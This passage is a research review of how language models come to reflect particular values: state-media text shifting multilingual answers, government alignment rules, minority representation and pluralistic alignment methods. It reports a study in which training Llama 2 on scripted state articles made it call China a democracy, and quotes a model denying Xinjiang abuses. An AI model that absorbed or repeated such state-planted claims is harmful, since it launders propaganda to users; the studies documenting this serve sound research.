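The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, further on one of three kinds of Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary web text. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after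 64,000 scripted articles it said that China is a democratic country.

The next two studies compared languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. In a larger test judged by a language model, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the bigger Claude Opus. Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave the same result.

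The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more strongly answers in its language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly more critical.

*Cross-National Audit* also reports a replication on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found the same relationship. Unlike the original study, the replication left out questions that a model refused to answer. This matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. Refusals to answer questions about a government can also result from state influence, so the replication may understate the problem for models that refuse often.

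None of these studies is conclusive on its own. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much text their languages have online, and Llama 2 is a small model that may not learn as commercial ones do. People who write in Chinese may also think better of China's government than people who write in English, but that would not explain why scripted articles moved Llama 2 further than unscripted ones on the same events. Together, the studies are strong evidence that state media affects commercial models, though they don't show how much of the difference between languages it causes.

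Someone who asks an American chatbot about Xi Jinping in Chinese may therefore get an answer that leans towards the official view, though the company may never have decided to adopt that view. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering, because the answer doesn't show the source, which readers would need to know to discount it. They also point out that this gives governments a new reason to fill the web with their own text.

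### When the state and a minority disagree

The targets conflict most where a government has an official view of a minority. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since July 2026, promotes a shared national identity and the use of Mandarin. Many Uyghurs and Tibetans would put their own language and religion first. The 2023 measures require providers to prevent ethnic and religious discrimination and also prohibit content that undermines national unity, and these two rules can conflict. For example, a Tibetan's complaint about the language of instruction in her son's school could fall under either rule.

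The scores from Gao and colleagues suggest which clause would take priority. They work at Minzu University of China, and their affiliations include a national research centre for minority languages. One of their examples concerns human rights in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live. GPT-4o answered that the treatment of people there might amount to crimes against humanity, while the new model replied that there is "no so-called human rights oppression issue in Xinjiang". Across all the Xinjiang questions, GPT-4o averaged 1 out of 5 and the new model 5.

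A Uyghur who believed that the authorities had wrongly detained her brother would find her account at the bottom of this scale. Treating the two positions as different cultural values that deserve equal respect isn't enough, because the dispute is partly about facts. Translating the model into Uyghur would only give her the government's position in her own language, though a test of language skills would count that as better service to the minority.

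### National models in Taiwan and the Gulf

A state can pay for a model without dictating its opinions. Taiwan's government sponsors TAIDE, a version of Meta's Llama trained further on Taiwanese text. Its developers built it partly to give public bodies an alternative to models from mainland China. Under Russia's definitions, TAIDE would be a national model rather than a sovereign one, and it may have inherited some of Llama's Western lean.

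Taiwan's digital ministry has also held alignment assemblies, in which ordinary citizens discuss how to govern AI. Companies have run similar consultations, but a ministry can turn the results into law, and voters can punish it for ignoring them. The case for the state is strongest here because the government organises the choice of values but leaves much of it to the public. This approach works only where people can criticise the government freely, and it suits general rules better than questions such as whether abortion is wrong.

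The Gulf states face a different difficulty because their language is spoken far beyond their borders. Organisations in Abu Dhabi and an American chip company launched Jais, a model for Arabic and English, in 2023. It is available to Arabic speakers from Morocco to Iraq, who live under different governments and sometimes struggle to understand one another's dialects. They include Sunni and Shia Muslims, Christians and people with no religion. Even within the United Arab Emirates, the great majority of residents are foreigners.

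If Jais took on the positions of the Emirati state, an Egyptian user would get values from a government that she can't vote for and that has no authority over her. The model's default values would be Emirati instead of Californian. If the model matched Arabic text on the web instead, it would favour whoever writes the most, including state-controlled media.

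## Minorities: representing groups and disagreement within a culture

Members of a religious or ethnic minority use the same chatbots as their neighbours and ask the same kinds of questions about food, marriage and school. A model that matches the country as a whole can still give a minority's members advice that most of them would reject. Unlike an election, a chatbot doesn't have to produce one result for everyone, so the majority gives up little if the model takes a minority's views as seriously as the majority's. A model should therefore represent minorities in their own right.

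The invented country with options A, B and C showed that a model can match a nation perfectly and a minority poorly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a more extreme case with two equal groups. In the first group 80% of people choose option A, and in the second 20% do, so the population splits evenly. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages also splits evenly overall. Its national score is perfect, but 60% of its answers for each group would have to change to match that group.

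The premise that the majority gives up little is weaker. It holds for private advice, but a school that uses a model to write a history lesson for a whole class has to choose one version.

### Which groups count, and who speaks for them?

Kurds in Turkey, deaf people and vegans are all minorities, and a developer can't build a separate target for every such group. Counting only the groups that the law recognises would let the state decide which minorities to represent. A minimum size would leave out the people whom a national average serves worst.

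Small groups are also hard to measure. In a national survey of 1,500 people, a community that makes up 5% of the population will have about 75 respondents. If they split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. For the ten or so who are women under 30, it is about 31 points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend dividing people into smaller groups only where the data show real differences. A model that shows groups disagreeing when they actually agree stereotypes them.

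A developer could ask community leaders instead, but a council of elders may not know or like what the young women think. Some of those women will disagree with most of their community. Suppose one of them asks a model whether she has to accept the husband her parents have chosen. The reason for protecting her community from the national majority was that being outnumbered shouldn't decide what advice a person gets, and the same reason applies to her within her community. The model can tell her what most members believe, but its developer would need a further reason to have it advise her as if she believed it too.

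This line of thought seems to imply that a model should treat people as individuals rather than as members of groups, and for personal advice it probably should. But some things minorities want, such as the survival of a language or control over sacred knowledge, belong to the group, and no member can settle them alone.

### One question, three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to handle disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether the law should let butchers slaughter animals without stunning them first. Jewish dietary law forbids stunning, Muslims disagree among themselves about it, and many other people think slaughter without it is cruel.

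**Overton pluralism** means giving the range of reasonable views in one answer. The model would explain that some people want a ban to spare animals pain, that others see a ban as an attack on religious freedom, and that a third group would allow the practice under conditions, such as stunning the animal right after the cut. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They suggest that developers could poll people and set a minimum level of support. If the minimum is 5% and Muslims make up 6% of the country, the model would leave out a position held by half of all Muslims and nobody else, because it has only 3% support. With no minimum, the model would have to include fringe claims.

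**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a particular viewpoint when asked. If a user asks for a Muslim view on stunning animals before slaughter, the model has to choose between the view of Muslims who accept stunning that doesn't kill the animal and the view of those who reject all stunning. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe. Someone also has to decide which viewpoints the model should refuse to adopt.

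**Distributional pluralism** means matching the distribution of answers in a chosen population, so if 65% of the country wants a ban, the model would favour it in 65% of its answers. This is useful for predicting a poll but strange for giving advice, because the answer each user gets depends on chance. If the developer chose the country's Muslims as the population, the proportions might reverse. Sorensen and colleagues ask, but don't settle, whose distribution a general product such as ChatGPT should match.

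So each kind of pluralism still depends on a decision about whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani make this explicit by separating the objective, which is one of the three kinds of pluralism, from the human reference, which is the people whose views are treated as correct. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A claim that a model is pluralistic means little unless it specifies both the objective and the reference.

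They sorted the research published up to mid-October 2026 in this way. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 were specific enough to classify, and those 29 contained 38 pairings of an objective with a human reference. Fourteen of the pairings concerned subgroups, but none of these used Overton pluralism. They therefore found no study that tested whether a model covers the range of opinion within a minority, as the young woman with the unwanted fiancé would need it to.

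*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) adds that opinion surveys reflect a society's inequalities. If the people with authority in a field have shaped which opinions count as respectable, copying the distribution of opinions preserves their advantage. The paper proposes weighting views by expertise and fairness as well as by how common they are, but it doesn't test this, and somebody would have to choose those weights too.

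A test of Overton pluralism needs two measures. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. If people hold three views and a model lists four, including two of those three, its coverage is two thirds and its validity is one half. A model could raise its coverage by listing more views, so a high coverage score means little without the validity score.

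Models can also mention a topic without representing people's views of it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares reviews by people with reviews that models wrote under persona prompts. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that people raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of people's perspectives. Models may also leave out a whole kind of reason. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that models' answers to everyday ethical questions generally lack religious content. However, its final benchmark keeps only the 150 of 343 questions on which models and 1,125 people differed most about how relevant religion was, so it is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

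Developers' current guidance is closest to Overton pluralism. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to give balanced information on contested questions and discourages them from volunteering opinions on divisive political issues. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) puts faithfulness to human intent first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms. Where a minority and its neighbours follow different norms, the model still has to judge which ones are relevant.

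### Letting a model play the group

Surveys of small groups are expensive, so many researchers have a model play the group's members instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested one such method, which aims to match a country's answer distribution without using any survey answers. It works in four steps:

1. A model picks the traits that matter for a question, such as religion or education. Age and gender are always included.
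2. The method combines these traits into groups, using public population statistics.
3. A small model invents a typical member of each group and several views that such people might hold.
4. A model estimates how answers would divide given each view, and the method averages these estimates within each group and then across groups.

The test covered 28,763 combinations of question and country from GlobalOpinionQA. Wu and colleagues compared the method with Modular Pluralism, an earlier approach that combines models trained on text from different communities. Across four small open models, the new method's distance from people's real answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower. With one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.268, compared with 0.355 for Modular Pluralism, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

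Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population (0.268 against 0.275 for the same model, where lower is better). The target was still the national distribution, so this improvement doesn't show that the method represented minorities better. Its estimates were worse for groups with more weight, which helps explain why reducing their influence improved the overall result. Equal weighting also depends on how the developer defines the groups, since splitting one group in two doubles its influence. No member of any group took part, so a good national result can't show that the simulated Muslims resemble real ones.

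Where surveys exist, training on real answers is an alternative. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on American poll results. Its average distance from people's answers was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions left out of the training. But training also had side effects, and a version trained on answers from a game show lost its creative abilities.

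The most direct evidence on how models imitate members of a group comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). The study had 3,200 human participants and covered 16 American identities, such as Black women, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered each question 100 times as a member of each group.

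If a model represents a group well, its answers should be closer to those of members than to outsiders' imitations of them, but often they weren't. Wang and colleagues asked what life is like for someone with a given identity and made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures of similarity on each of the four models. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The problem didn't appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

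Wang and colleagues think the training text is the cause. Writers rarely state their identity, so a model prompted with "blind person" draws mostly on text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. Using a name typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" usually brought answers closer to those of real Black men and women, but some difference remained.

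The models' answers also varied less than those of the groups' members on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five answer categories across 100 responses. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't help much, because its text became incoherent before its meaning varied as much as that of people's answers.

All four of those models date from 2023, but flattening persists in newer ones. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, on 55 World Values Survey questions, using the profiles of 1,000 real respondents. The profiles listed traits such as age, education, occupation and continent. Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the person, with the profile, and with an invented conversation in which a person with that profile asked for career or investment advice.

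Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. GPT-5.1's average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. Zhong and colleagues also counted how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the middle of that person's group than the person's own answers were. Comparing respondents with others from the same group gave a human baseline of about 50%. For five models the figure was between 55% and 83%, and for GPT-5.1 it was 81%. The results for these five models were well above chance in a test that shuffled the group labels 10,000 times.

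Some of this is unavoidable, because a forecaster who knows only someone's age, schooling and occupation will usually do best by guessing near the middle of the group. A model that always guessed the exact middle would score close to 100%. The result therefore shows that a profile contains too little information to stand in for a person, however good the model is, and it isn't evidence that the models are especially prejudiced.

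Conversations reduced the pull towards the middle, and for GPT-5.1 the figure fell to 32%. Zhong and colleagues take this as a partial recovery of individuality, but GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the stereotype without getting closer to the individual's own. Its accuracy fell to 0.539 with the career conversations and 0.574 with the investment ones, both lower than its accuracy with no information about the person.

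### Asking people directly

The obvious remedy is to ask the people themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to several of 21 models. They were asked to raise some topics that mattered to them and some on which their community disagrees. They rated up to four replies to their first message on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to a detailed profile of the person.

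Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate one group choosing a model for everyone. In one simulation, they repeatedly drew 100 Americans, let them pick their favourite model, and checked how the rest would have rated it. When all 100 were white, the average rating across the population was, if anything, higher than when the 100 were representative, but non-white participants were worse off. This result, based on real people's ratings, is an example of the problem that Wu and Bodhwani describe in theory. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American's first choice among the four replies, so no single model could have pleased most participants.

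In PRISM, identity explained only part of what people wanted. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and even people who asked the same thing differed in which answers they liked. These results support listening to individuals at least as much as they support adding more groups. But the participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

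Another weakness of asking people is that they can only choose from the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants picked their favourite reply to everyday requests from a set that included traditional and secular versions. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for instance, might want words about faith or purely secular comfort. Preferences varied widely within each country. The replies that 21 models wrote in English were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

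This affects PRISM too. If all four replies are secular, a religious participant's choice can't show whether she wanted a religious one. Zhang and colleagues found a simple fix, which is to ask one model to write four replies that reflect different values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. When they retrained models towards a given set of values, standard data barely worked, while data from the more varied replies produced models that beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A model made the choices in that experiment, so the results show that the method can teach a preference, but not that people who hold that preference would be satisfied with the retrained model.

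They then used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement among raters.

In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) added eight small modules to a model and used such data to train it to choose between them based on the question and the user's demographic profile. A GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to the original model's 78% of the time on Community Alignment and 77% on PRISM, compared with about 65% for models that learned a single set of values for everyone. These results are good evidence against averaging values across users, but the method still uses the profile to choose an answer, so a user who disagrees with people like her could get an answer that reflects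 their views rather than hers.

### From being represented to deciding

Asking people for their views still leaves a lot of power with whoever asks. Kirk and colleagues call participation in their own project "thin" because the people who provide feedback rarely share in the profits. Language also limits who can take part. Meta offered the Indian part of its survey only in Hindi and English, but millions of Santals, an Indigenous people in eastern India, speak Santali.

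The Indian government's Bhashini programme, launched in 2022, provides translation and speech tools for the 22 languages on the constitution's official list, including Santali. These tools can help a Santal farmer learn about a crop subsidy in her own language. If the government wants to open a mine on her village's land, they can also translate its case for the mine accurately. But her view of the land gets into the system only if somebody asks for it. The authorities could also use the technology to monitor what Santals write.

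Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. The best-known version is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out in 2019. Authority to control goes furthest beyond representation, because it lets a community refuse the use of its data.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put this into practice. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It turned down an American company that wanted to buy the data, and licenses its work on terms meant to benefit Māori. When OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained partly on Māori audio from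 the web, members of Te Hiku's team called it colonisation and asked who had given permission. Under the CARE principles, a lack of permission would count against Whisper even if it understood Māori well.

Kush Varshney makes a similar case about values in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023). Colonial powers changed the beliefs of the people they ruled, and Varshney argues that companies repeat this when they treat one morality as absolute and train it into models for everyone. Varshney's proposed remedy includes open models that communities can align for themselves, drawing on traditions of thought that Western philosophy has excluded. If Varshney is right, better surveys of Santals would not be enough, because a company would still decide which answers to use.

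Community control has drawbacks too. Few minorities have Te Hiku's skills or the money to train and maintain a model, and a government can retrain an open model as easily as a village can. Community control also brings back the question of who speaks for the group. A council with authority over a community's model could remove the answers that a dissenting member most needs, and she might then be better off with a foreign chatbot that sets out several views. The case for community control is strongest for things members hold in common, such as recordings of their language or sacred stories, and much weaker for advice to one member about her own marriage.
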